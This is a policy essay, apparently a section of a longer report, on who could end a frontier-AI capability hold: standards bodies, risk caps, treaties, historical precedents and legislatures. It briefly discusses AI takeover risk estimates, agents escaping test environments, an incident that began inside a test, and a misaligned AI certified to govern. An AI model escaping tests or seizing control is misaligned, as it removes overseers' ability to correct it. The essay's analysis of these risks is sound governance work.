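Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI in July 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had confirmed the three companies were working on one. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says it is expected to set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and to certify outside auditors. The founders hadn't decided whether the body would also test models itself, and nobody had set out what it could do to a company that broke the rules.

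The plan is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA is effective mostly because of that supervision. Federal law requires nearly every firm that deals with the public to join, so expulsion puts a broker out of business. The Commission also approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

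The AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but Stan reports that the plan stalled when a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration. Without federal oversight, a developer could leave the Standards Authority as soon as it received an unwelcome ruling, so the body as designed couldn't stop a company that wanted to go ahead. It might still write good tests, which a legislature could adopt later.

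*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes an early version of this idea that deals directly with holds. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers hear about it and pause related work too. They study the problem, add safeguards, and resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds. In one version of the scheme, several developers hire the same "mutual auditor" and agree to all pause if any one of their models fails.

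A shared auditor solves two problems with the 2026 holds, because no developer falls behind by stopping and none can shop for a more lenient judge. The burden of proof is similar to a clinical hold's. The auditor has to find a dangerous capability before anyone must stop, and the developers then have to show that they have dealt with it. But the auditor's power would come from a contract, and a company could break it and pay damages. Those damages might be small compared with the value of being first to build a much better model.

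Alaga and Schuett's main legal worry is antitrust (competition) law, and government supervision can help with that too. In 1975 the US Supreme Court held that antitrust law didn't apply to the fixed commissions that New York Stock Exchange members charged, because the Securities and Exchange Commission had the power to supervise those commissions. A standards body that no government supervises would not have that protection if it told its members to stop training.

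### A limit on estimated risk

Under the scheme that AI Futures Project published in August 2026, several embedded assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would cap the weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company. Nobody would have to declare that a hold is over, because a company could go ahead whenever its average was within the cap.

In its example, the group estimates that companies going at full speed would take about 1.5 years to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything. It estimates that this pace would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With the scheme in place, the United States might reduce this to about 40% while staying ahead of China. Split among three companies, that risk comes to roughly 1% per company per month.

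If each of the three companies has a 99% chance of getting through a month without a catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the chance that all three get through 17 months is 0.99 to the 51st power, or about 60%. The total risk is therefore about 40%. For the full 18 months, it is about 42%.

This also shows a problem with a monthly limit. If the assessors slow the companies down so that the same progress takes three years, and each company runs at its limit throughout, the total risk rises to about 66%, which is not much better than 75%. To keep the total at 40% over three years, the government would have to cut the monthly limit to less than 0.5%, and cut it again if more companies reached the frontier. The government should therefore set the total risk it is willing to accept and work out the monthly limit from that.

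AI Futures Project admits that a 1% monthly risk is "enormously high". The American aviation regulator allows a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours. A risk of 1% per month is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the failure would permanently disempower humanity rather than destroy an aeroplane. The group would accept this risk only because it assumes that other countries may not regulate adequately. The lifting rule assumes that a hold prevents the danger while it lasts, but stopping doesn't reduce the risk to zero if a rival would build the same systems anyway. The group would even let the government raise the limit if China sped up. A company could then get permission to take more risk without having made anything safer. Anthropic's policy similarly ties the company's willingness to pause to its lead over competitors.

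Whether a company may continue also depends heavily on how the government combines the estimates. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 2%. With equal weights the average is 0.9%, and the company may continue. If the most worried assessor counts double, the average is nearly 1.2%, and it must stop. Taking the middle estimate instead would make it harder for a company to get permission by corrupting one assessor, but it would also ignore a lone assessor who had found something terrible. If the third assessor said 50%, the middle estimate would still be 0.5%.

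AI Futures Project lists several objections of its own. Companies will press the assessors to find their AI safe, and it is hard to build an institution that can withstand this pressure. A bad version of the scheme could crowd out simpler rules that are harder to game. A government could also use it to punish a company it disliked. Corruption would be harder to prove than under a cap on computing power, which applies to everyone. If a company bribed officials to ignore a breach of the cap, investigators could uncover the breach, but nobody can prove that a particular risk estimate of 1.3% was biased, because the estimate is a judgement.

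The scheme also needs assessors who can make good quantitative estimates, and the group concedes that METR's risk report contained none. Since nobody can grade assessors on how well they predict extinction, a government could ask them to predict smaller events, such as how many times a company's agents will escape a test environment in the next three months, and give more weight to those who do well. This would identify assessors who predict even smaller events badly, though doing well wouldn't guarantee good judgement about catastrophes.

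### The pause on dangerous virus research

A US government agency has already lifted one research hold after outside experts reported. The hold covered some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities and which some virologists use to study how a virus might cause a pandemic. In October 2014, after a series of safety failures at government laboratories, the Obama administration stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause affected about 20 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted roughly half of them.

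The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, what to do next. A consulting firm studied the risks and benefits, and in May 2016 the board concluded that a small part of the research was risky enough to need extra review before anyone funded it. The board did not find the research safe. In January 2017 the White House said that an agency could lift the pause once it had adopted such a review. The Department of Health and Human Services did so in December 2017, and NIH ended the pause the same day, 19 months after the board reported.

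The hold could end once a review procedure existed, and the hard question of which experiments were safe enough was left to that procedure. The procedure was much less public than the debate had been. The department approved two influenza projects in 2018 without announcing it, and most people learned of them from the journal *Science* the following year. The department didn't name the reviewers. NIH, which wanted to fund good virology, chose which proposals to send them and sent very few. In 2023 the advisory board said the definition of risky research was too narrow.

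The policy has not lasted. In May 2024 the White House published a broader one, to take effect a year later. On 5 May 2025, the day before it took effect, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a replacement was ready. He gave his science office 120 days to write it, and the office missed that deadline. This second pause began without a report from the advisory board, and many virologists complained that they couldn't tell which experiments it covered.

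An executive agency can evidently lift a hold in a reasonable time without new legislation. But a hold that rests on a president's authority can end or return when the president changes, whatever the experts think. That would make planning hard for AI developers and for anyone relying on the hold for protection. The method also wouldn't transfer directly to AI. The government could stop these experiments by withholding grants, but that didn't affect privately funded work, and private investors pay for nearly all frontier AI.

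## Could an international scientific panel or treaty body certify it?

A national certifier can hold back only the developers in its own country. AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States stopped alone, China would take about a year to catch up, whereas an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades. Governments that distrust each other would have to accept how such an agreement ends, and many people would like to leave that decision to scientists.

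A scientific panel can assess evidence without deciding anything. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has reported on global warming since 1990, but no country has to burn less coal because of its reports. Both international panels that report on AI also only assess evidence. A treaty body, by contrast, can change what its members are allowed to do.

### The panels that exist

The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals rather than as government representatives, and no more than two can share a nationality or an employer. The Secretary-General proposed the members after an open call, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, calling the panel an overreach by the UN.

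The panel has to summarise existing research on the benefits and risks of AI each year, with the first report due in time for a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026. The Assembly excluded military uses of AI and wanted the reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can't order a government to keep or lift a hold. It also can't make a developer hand over a model, and would have to judge unreleased systems mostly from what companies choose to disclose.

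The International AI Safety Report is older and closer to the subject. It grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, and its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 100 experts contributed to each. Some 30 governments nominate advisers, but Bengio and his writers have the final say over the text. They make no policy recommendations, and where experts disagree, they describe the disagreement without settling it. The United States backed the first edition but not the second.

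Governments could give either panel the power to certify, but that would change who sat on it. At present a government loses little if a scientist it dislikes gets a seat. If the panel's verdict determined whether an industry worth trillions of dollars could move ahead, governments would fight over appointments. It would be safer to leave the panels as they are and have another body decide, using their reports as a shared account of the facts.

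### Who could declare a scientific consensus?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people soon signed. It would prohibit the development of superintelligence until a "broad scientific consensus" holds that the work will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly calls for a halt until "the field achieves justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. Neither document specifies who would decide whether its condition had been met.

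The answer would depend largely on who counts as a scientist. People who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to become safety researchers, so a vote among safety researchers would tend to keep the prohibition. A vote among everyone who publishes on machine learning would include many people who have never worked on safety. Those who know the frontier models best often work for, and own shares in, the companies that build them.

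When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argued for a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, researchers were far from agreeing even on the size of the danger. The paper cites a 2023 survey of people at top AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task.

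It also matters what share of scientists counts as a consensus. Suppose that 90% of scientists put the risk of lifting the prohibition at 0.1%, and the other 10% put it at 20%. Most people would call that a broad consensus that lifting is safe. But the average estimate is about 2.1%, and the lifting rule's threshold is 1% if a mistaken lifting is 99 times as bad as a mistaken continuation. Even if 95% of scientists gave the lower estimate, the average would be about 1.1%, still above the threshold. Counting only how many scientists agree ignores how worried the minority is, but averaging would let 2% of the scientists keep the prohibition in place by answering 50%.

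Somebody also has to announce the result. In most sciences nobody does, and the consensus is whatever ends up in the textbooks. Finke suggests giving experts a list of problems like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, which have a more formal process. The private institute that offers the prizes pays only if a published solution has stood for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of one of the problems in 2002 and 2003, and the institute awarded him the prize in 2010.

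Alignment researchers could copy the waiting period, which gives critics time to find mistakes. But mathematicians can check a proof line by line, whereas a claim that a training method will work on a more capable system remains partly a prediction until somebody builds that system.

Finke also suggests surveying AI experts in the United States and China about which risks matter and which remedies look promising. He expects that a survey today would produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority, though he thinks opinions will converge as the risks become more apparent. If he is right, nobody can yet meet a condition that requires "broad scientific consensus".

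### Finke's five-year agreement

Finke proposes a way for governments to agree on limits before they agree on how to end them. He assumes that China and NATO members sign an agreement capping the computing power used to train an AI system. The cap takes effect immediately and lasts five years. During that time the parties set up a new organisation, which studies the problem and proposes conditions for relaxing the cap. Those conditions must deal with rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society, such as very rapid job losses.

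The parties then have to accept the conditions. If they can't agree by the end of the five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Once they accept the conditions, the organisation determines whether anyone has met them. So the experts would judge whether the evidence meets the governments' standard for what is safe enough.

Finke considers leaving more of this to a council of experts. The council might estimate, for example, how likely AI is to cause human extinction over the next 25 years with the agreement and without it. The agreement would end when it no longer made much difference. (His text has the comparison the wrong way round, presumably by a slip.)

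Finke has two reasons for not letting the council decide alone. A government may weigh the dangers differently, for example by caring more about mass unemployment and less about rogue AI. The governments may also all be more cautious than the council, or all less cautious. In either case, they would see the council's power as a loss of sovereignty and be less willing to sign. He adds that requiring the parties' consent guards against conditions that are too lax as well as too strict, since he expects some signatories to worry about AI much more than others.

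These are good reasons, and they fit the lifting rule. Experts can estimate q, the probability that the blocked systems are unsafe, but they have no special knowledge of how much a country should be willing to lose by waiting.

A government that wants the cap to end can reject every condition the organisation proposes and then refuse the extension, which ends the agreement by default. NATO has 32 members, so with China there would be 33 parties. If each independently had a 98% chance of accepting a given set of conditions, the chance that all of them would accept would be only about 51%. Finke allows for a variation that requires only some of the parties to consent. That would make agreement on the conditions much more likely, but the parties would have to negotiate which countries' consent counts, and the countries left out might not sign.

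Any party could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so signatories should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. About 72% of the 86 agreements in one study required more than four months' notice. Finke would leave the withdrawal clause out if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

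The conditions for ending a hold can give unexpected parties power over when it ends. Suppose the cap could rise only after two years without a serious AI incident. Finke points out that anyone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose. Or suppose, as Scher and colleagues suggest, that the limits could end only once a joint global AI project is proceeding with due caution. If that condition required a particular country to join, that country could keep the limits in force by staying out.

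### Two plans for the United States and China

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would stop AI development at a lower level and for longer, potentially for decades. Their proposed agreement prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, roughly a quarter of what the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring. The agreement also restricts research into better algorithms, which would otherwise let AI keep improving below the limit.

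An Executive Council governs the agreement, and its first members are the United States and China. Other powerful countries may join later, but Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changes so that the agreement can respond quickly. The limits can change after the agreement takes effect, so in practice the two governments that lead the AI race would decide together when it may resume, and either could presumably block an increase in the limits. Scher and colleagues also say that nobody now knows how to align very advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body". That is their argument for a long halt, but it also means that the Council would start with no reliable way to tell when to end it.

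AI 2040's Plan A also depends on the two governments, which would raise their shared ceiling on capability together before the long pause. According to Astral Codex Ten, other countries are "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" that follow the rules in exchange for access to the AI and a share of the wealth it creates.

The scenario includes an example of how the United States and China would settle a dispute. In 2031 a Chinese company finds a promising way to let AI systems keep learning after their release. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators are alarmed, because safety cases rest on testing a model before people use it. The American president calls Xi Jinping. In AI Futures Project's words, "They bargain and threaten. They yell at each other." Xi finally agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. More generally, the world bans training practices that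 most nations consider unsafe, with each nation "weighted by bargaining clout".

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, objects that this is not a decision procedure. Countries sign agreements largely to replace contests of strength with rules, as World Trade Organization members do when they accept its dispute settlement system. The critique suggests that the scenario probably lacks such a procedure because any that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

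*a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* explains that under Plan A, China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its in Mongolia, where the other country could seize them. The gap matters more because, if the deal collapsed, each side would destroy its own chips before the other could take them. This threat is modelled on nuclear deterrence, but radar can show that missiles are in the air. In the critique's view, nuclear deterrence might have worked less well if the only warning had been a verdict from a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing.

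One of the scenario's writers replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, would gladly adopt a better structure, and still thinks that openness plus case-by-case bargaining is much better than what exists now. That is a fair comparison with having no deal, but it doesn't help a president decide whether to sign, because signing would put a large part of the country's economy at a rival's mercy.

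Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* identifies another problem for whoever decides, because each algorithm they ban makes a later breach of the deal more dangerous. Companies must publish new algorithms, and the Consortium (the group of governments behind the deal) rules on which are too dangerous to use, so the banned ones accumulate in public. A country that broke the deal could apply all of them almost at once, and with enough hidden computing power might reach superintelligence within a week.

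Plan A has a second ending that no other proposal shares. Around 2040, people hand some powers of government to AI systems, once they are very certain the systems are aligned. According to Astral Codex Ten, if those systems then advised waiting until 2100 to build superintelligence, people should wait. Humans would therefore certify the handover, with a great deal of help from AI, and the AI systems would in effect certify the later move to superintelligence. If humans mistakenly certified a misaligned system, it would be in charge of that later decision.

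| Proposal | Who writes the exit conditions | Who ends the limits | What happens if nobody agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | The statement gives two broad ones | Not stated | The prohibition continues |
| Finke | A new organisation, with the parties' consent | The organisation, by finding that the conditions are met | The agreement ends after five years |
| Scher and colleagues | The Executive Council could make them more precise | The Executive Council, at first the United States and China | The limits continue |
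| AI 2040 | Nobody in advance | The United States and China, by bargaining | The ceiling stays where it is, unless the deal collapses |

### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone treaties are the best example of scientists and governments sharing this kind of work. In 1985 countries signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research but not to cuts. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol set binding limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Finke based his new organisation partly on this sequence, but would impose the limits first and set only the exit conditions later.

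The parties to the Protocol must reassess the limits at least every four years, using the latest evidence from three expert panels. One panel covers the state of the ozone layer, one the effects of its loss on people and nature, and one the technology and cost of alternatives. Only the parties vote on the limits, and they try to reach a consensus first. If they can't, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The new limit binds every party six months after official notice, including those that voted against it, without needing to be ratified.

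This let the parties update the treaty as the science advanced. The 1987 text would only have halved CFC use by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for richer countries forward to 1996. They have made such adjustments by consensus, though the possibility of a vote probably discouraged countries from holding out.

Nearly all these changes tightened the limits, whereas a body that ended an AI hold would loosen limits. The Protocol's closest parallel is its exemptions. Richer countries had to stop using methyl bromide, a pesticide, in 2005, but a government could ask for an exemption for a critical use. The burden was on the government to show that farmers had no feasible alternative. Experts reviewed the requests and the parties decided. In 2003 the parties deadlocked over the American request and had to call an extraordinary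 meeting the following spring, where they let the United States use about 35% of its 1991 level. The exemptions shrank over the next decade as alternatives improved.

The system worked partly because nearly everyone wanted the same result. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, and all countries could see the ozone hole in satellite data. A mistaken exemption allowed a few thousand extra tonnes of pesticide, and the parties could refuse the next request. With AI, the two countries that matter most would be deciding whether to let each other build something that might give one of them a lasting advantage. Neither is likely to accept a rule that lets other countries outvote it.

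### The whaling moratorium

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero from the 1985–86 season. Whalers had driven several species close to extinction, and scientists couldn't say with confidence how many whales remained. The ban was meant to be provisional, and the Commission committed to assess its effects by 1990 and "consider" other catch limits. Changing a limit takes a three-quarters majority.

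The Commission's Scientific Committee knew that its data were poor, so it spent years looking for a way to set catch limits that would still be safe if the data were wrong. Several teams wrote competing rules for calculating a limit from past catches and new population counts. The committee then tested each rule in computer simulations of 100 years of whaling, in which whalers had under-reported their past catches, counts were biased, or disease suddenly killed half the whales. The winning rule allows no whaling from a population that it estimates to be below 54% of its original size.

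This exit condition was about as good as anyone could hope for, because it was numerical, its designers had tested it against their own possible mistakes, and the scientists recommended it unanimously. The Commission declined to adopt it at its 1993 meeting in Kyoto. Philip Hammond, the British biologist who chaired the committee, resigned. His letter asked what the point of a scientific committee was if its unanimous recommendations on such an important matter were "treated with such contempt".

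The Commission accepted the procedure in principle a year later but wouldn't use it until members agreed on an inspection system. They had good reason to want one, since Russian scientists revealed in the early 1990s that the Soviet Union had secretly killed about 180,000 more whales than it had reported. But the talks on inspection dragged on until 2006 and then stalled. Many members opposed commercial whaling altogether, so no inspection system would have satisfied them.

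A change needed three-quarters of the votes, so these members could block one without persuading the others. In 2018 Japan proposed a package that would have let some commercial whaling resume. It needed 51 votes and got 27, with 41 against. Japan left the Commission the next year and resumed whaling in its own waters. Norway had objected to the moratorium at the start, so it wasn't bound by it, and it has hunted commercially since 1993. The ban still applies to the members that accepted it.

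The committee had answered how many whales people could kill without endangering a population, but it couldn't answer whether people should kill whales, so this was not simply a victory of politics over science. In the lifting rule's terms, the scientists had made q very low, but for a country that saw no value in whaling, D was close to zero, so no q would have been low enough.

Finke notes that some people think certain levels of AI should never exist. Their governments might likewise join an AI treaty with exit conditions while intending to vote against every exit. To keep them from blocking an exit, the treaty could raise the limit automatically once the certifier finds the conditions met, unless a large majority objects within, say, 90 days. The whaling commission had only promised to consider a change. But an automatic increase is dangerous if the conditions turn out to be badly written,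 and governments have had far less practice with AI than the whale biologists had with whales. A sensible compromise might make small increases automatic and require a vote for any increase beyond a stated total.

### A pause built into the chips

All these arrangements depend on governments continuing to obey a rule. Governments could instead try to use hardware to make the hold continue by default, by replacing chips that can train AI models with chips that can't. People could still use AI, but even if governments voted to resume frontier training or left the treaty, they would first have to manufacture training chips again.

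This means training could become legal before it was physically possible. If Finke's agreement expired after five years because the parties couldn't agree, companies with idle data centres could start training the same day. If governments had replaced the training chips, the companies would have to wait for new ones, possibly for years, and other governments would probably notice the factories making them. A mistaken decision to lift the hold would also be easier to reverse if somebody noticed the mistake before the chips were ready.

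The same delay applies if the certifier is right that alignment has been solved. No one could benefit without waiting for the factories, which makes every mistaken continuation of the hold more harmful. Whoever controls chip production would also gain part of the authority over the hold. Astral Codex Ten counts only a few factories that can make AI chips, including those of TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. A government with influence over them could block a restart that the treaty body had approved, or get its own chips first.

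Replacing known chips with ones that can't train models would also increase the advantage of cheating. Astral Codex Ten reports AI Futures Project's estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. A cheat with the missing 1.5% would have a small share of the world's training capacity while the other chips could still train models, but all of it once they were replaced. Governments would therefore need to be much surer that they had found every large stockpile before they replaced the chips they knew about.

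## What should legislatures decide, and where have AI laws put the burden so far?

Ending a capability hold, like ending the whaling moratorium, involves questions of both fact and value. How likely the blocked systems are to cause a disaster is a factual question, even if nobody can answer it well yet, but deciding how much risk to accept, and for what gain, is a value judgment.

Suppose two senators agree that there is a 0.5% chance that the systems are unsafe. One thinks that lifting the hold by mistake would be 99 times as bad as continuing it by mistake, so under the lifting rule she would end the hold at any risk below 1%. The other thinks it would be 999 times as bad, so he would wait until the risk fell below 0.1%. They agree on the facts, and more tests would lead them to the same decision only by moving the estimate above 1% or below 0.1%.

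The case for having an elected body decide this question is that nobody is an expert on it. Everyone would bear the risk, including people who never use AI, and they can vote out a legislator but not a scientist or a chief executive.

Dutch flood law shows that a legislature can specify precisely how much risk is acceptable. Since 2017 the law has set a maximum yearly probability of flooding for each stretch of major dike. It aims to ensure that by 2050 nobody living behind the dikes faces more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. Engineers use long records of storms and river levels to work out whether each dike is strong enough.

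The two questions overlap. For example, METR's technical choice about how to score a model's cheating could determine whether a hold applied. Elected bodies also answer only to their own voters. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a vote in Congress to end a hold would expose the other 96% to a risk they had no say in.

### What counts as public buy-in?

The Statement on Superintelligence requires both scientific consensus and "strong public buy-in" before its prohibition can end, so scientists couldn't end it by themselves. The statement doesn't define "strong public buy-in". In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published with the statement, 64% thought that superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. A poll like this shows that people are worried now, but not what they would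 accept after ten years of safety research.

A referendum would give a clearer answer, though not necessarily a better one. In November 1978 Austrians voted on whether to start up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. Opponents won by fewer than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million, and the reactor never ran. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, so some people probably voted against him rather than the reactor. An equally narrow win for supporters would have approved the reactor, but hardly anyone would have called it strong buy-in.

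In September 2026, OpenAI appealed to "informed democratic choices". An informed choice is slightly different from buy-in, which people can give without understanding much. It requires people to know what the companies know, and they could also refuse. OpenAI's leaders in 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, already wanted people to set the limits and goals of powerful AI democratically, according to The Decoder's *openai bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.

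A legislative vote is the most practical test of buy-in because it has rules about who votes and what counts as winning. It also requires someone to write down exactly what people are agreeing to.

### Three jobs for a legislature

A legislature could write the exit conditions and let an agency find that developers have met them. It could keep the last word for itself. Or it could set a date on which the hold lapses unless it votes for a renewal. The roles differ most when the legislature can't agree on anything:

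| Role of Congress | Who judges the evidence | What happens if Congress deadlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Write the conditions, delegate the finding | An agency | The agency can still end the hold |
| Keep a final vote | An agency advises, then Congress votes | The hold continues |
| Set an end date | Nobody has to | The hold lapses |

**Delegation** works best when the conditions are as specific as Vogtle 3's. Since 2024, American courts have not deferred to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so if Congress required only "adequate safeguards" from developers, judges might decide what that meant. Congress could avoid this by expressly letting the agency define the term. It would also have to state clearly that the agency can stop a training run, because the Supreme Court held in 2022 that agencies need clear authority for decisions of great economic and political significance.

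**A final vote** by Congress cannot take its simplest form, which would let the agency end the hold unless either the House or the Senate objected. Congress used to write such one-house vetoes into many laws, but the Supreme Court ruled against one in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An immigration judge had allowed Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born student who had overstayed his visa, to remain in the United States. In December 1975 the House cancelled that decision on its own, as the law then allowed. The Court ruled 7 to 2 that the House could not do this. Cancelling the decision changed Chadha's legal rights, so it was an act of legislation, and the Constitution requires legislation to pass both houses and go to the president.

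Congress has two lawful substitutes, one that favours lifting the hold and one that favours keeping it. Under the first, the agency's finding would take effect unless Congress passed a joint resolution of disapproval. The president could veto that resolution, and probably would if his own appointees had made the finding. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so 34 senators could be enough to keep the hold lifted. This happened in 2019, when both houses voted to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, President Trump vetoed the resolutions, and the Senate failed to override him.

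Alternatively, the hold could continue until Congress passes a joint resolution of approval. Either house could then keep the hold in place by doing nothing, which in practice restores the one-house veto that *Chadha* struck down. The president could also keep it in place by vetoing the resolution. So could 41 senators by refusing to end debate, unless the law limited debate and set a deadline for the vote.

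Congress has held a vote of this kind on nuclear waste. A 1982 law let a state reject a federal waste site, but both houses could overrule the state under a fast procedure. Nevada's governor rejected the site at Yucca Mountain in April 2002, and Congress had overruled him by July. The vote settled only that the country was willing to put the waste there. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still had to judge whether the site was safe, and the government abandoned the project before the commission reached a decision.

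**An end date** means that supporters of a hold must win a new vote to keep it. In 1994 Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years. The ban lapsed in September 2004 because Congress didn't renew it, although polls found that most Americans wanted to keep it. An end date prevents a hold from lasting indefinitely through neglect, as the whaling moratorium has for some countries. But if the danger is catastrophic, an end date is the worst of the three options, because the hold ends if the legislature deadlocks.

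The right length for a hold is also hard to choose. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, criticised a proposed three-year limit on state AI laws by saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". A five-year hold would cover even more change. If Congress renewed the hold every year instead, opponents would have an annual chance to end it.

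### Slow, lobbied and short of experts

The most common objection to giving legislatures a role is that they are slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Slowness matters most if Congress has to vote each time the limit goes up. If a hold ended in eight small steps, Congress would have to pass eight acts. If Congress instead wrote the conditions for raising the limit into law, it would have to pass only one act, plus an amendment whenever someone found a mistake in the conditions.

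Lobbying is a more serious problem, because the companies that want the hold to end would help write the conditions for ending it. Anthropic sent Congress a draft bill that later leaked. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the bill would override significant parts of state law and seemed to set an "enormously high bar" for the government to block an AI system. Amodei replied at length and pointed to state safety laws that Anthropic had supported.

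Trade groups also use economic forecasts. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The industry doesn't always win. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Companies also lobby agencies, often with less publicity than a Senate vote attracts.

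Few legislators know much about AI, and Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Legislators can decide how much risk is acceptable without understanding a model's internal workings, but they need technical help to write conditions that cover the actual danger, as a bill introduced in July 2026 shows.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would cover only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released.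 The bill also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, this would exempt a new system in its first year on sale, when regulators know least about it.

### Who must prove what under AI laws

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to putting a burden of proof on developers. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Models with such capabilities count as having systemic risk, and their developers must test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Article 52 lets a developer argue that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception, but if the developer can't demonstrate this, the model still counts as having systemic risk.

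The developer can therefore lose for lack of evidence, but only on the question of whether the extra duties apply. It doesn't have to persuade anyone that the model is safe before selling it. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it must show that this is "necessary and appropriate". If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These powers concern models on the market, so they would do little to stop a training run.

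American state laws require less. California's SB 53 makes the largest developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act went further when it passed in June 2025. It forbade a large developer to release a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the state would have had to prove in court that the risk was unreasonable. Amendments in 2026 removed the prohibition and left rules much like California's, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The act takes effect in January 2027. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups both state laws with Illinois's SB 315 as transparency bills that Anthropic supported.

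| Law or bill | What the developer must do or show | When the government can stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ operations, show that the model is an exception or accept extra safety duties | When the Commission finds it "necessary and appropriate" to restrict sales |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | No approval step; fines for breaches |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | No approval step; fines for breaches |
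| Illinois SB 315 | Disclose safety information | No approval step |
| California SB 813 (proposed) | Nothing compulsory; may seek a private certificate | No approval step |
| California AB 1405 (proposed) | Nothing new; AI auditors must enrol with the state | No approval step |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Undergo audits and assess catastrophic risks | When the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
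| AI Kill Switch Act (federal bill) | Keep a way to shut the system down | After a reported incident |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (federal bill) | Get federal approval before deploying advanced AI | Whenever approval is missing |

Disclosure laws give outsiders evidence, but companies have a lot of control over what they promise. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its own, stricter policy. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real".

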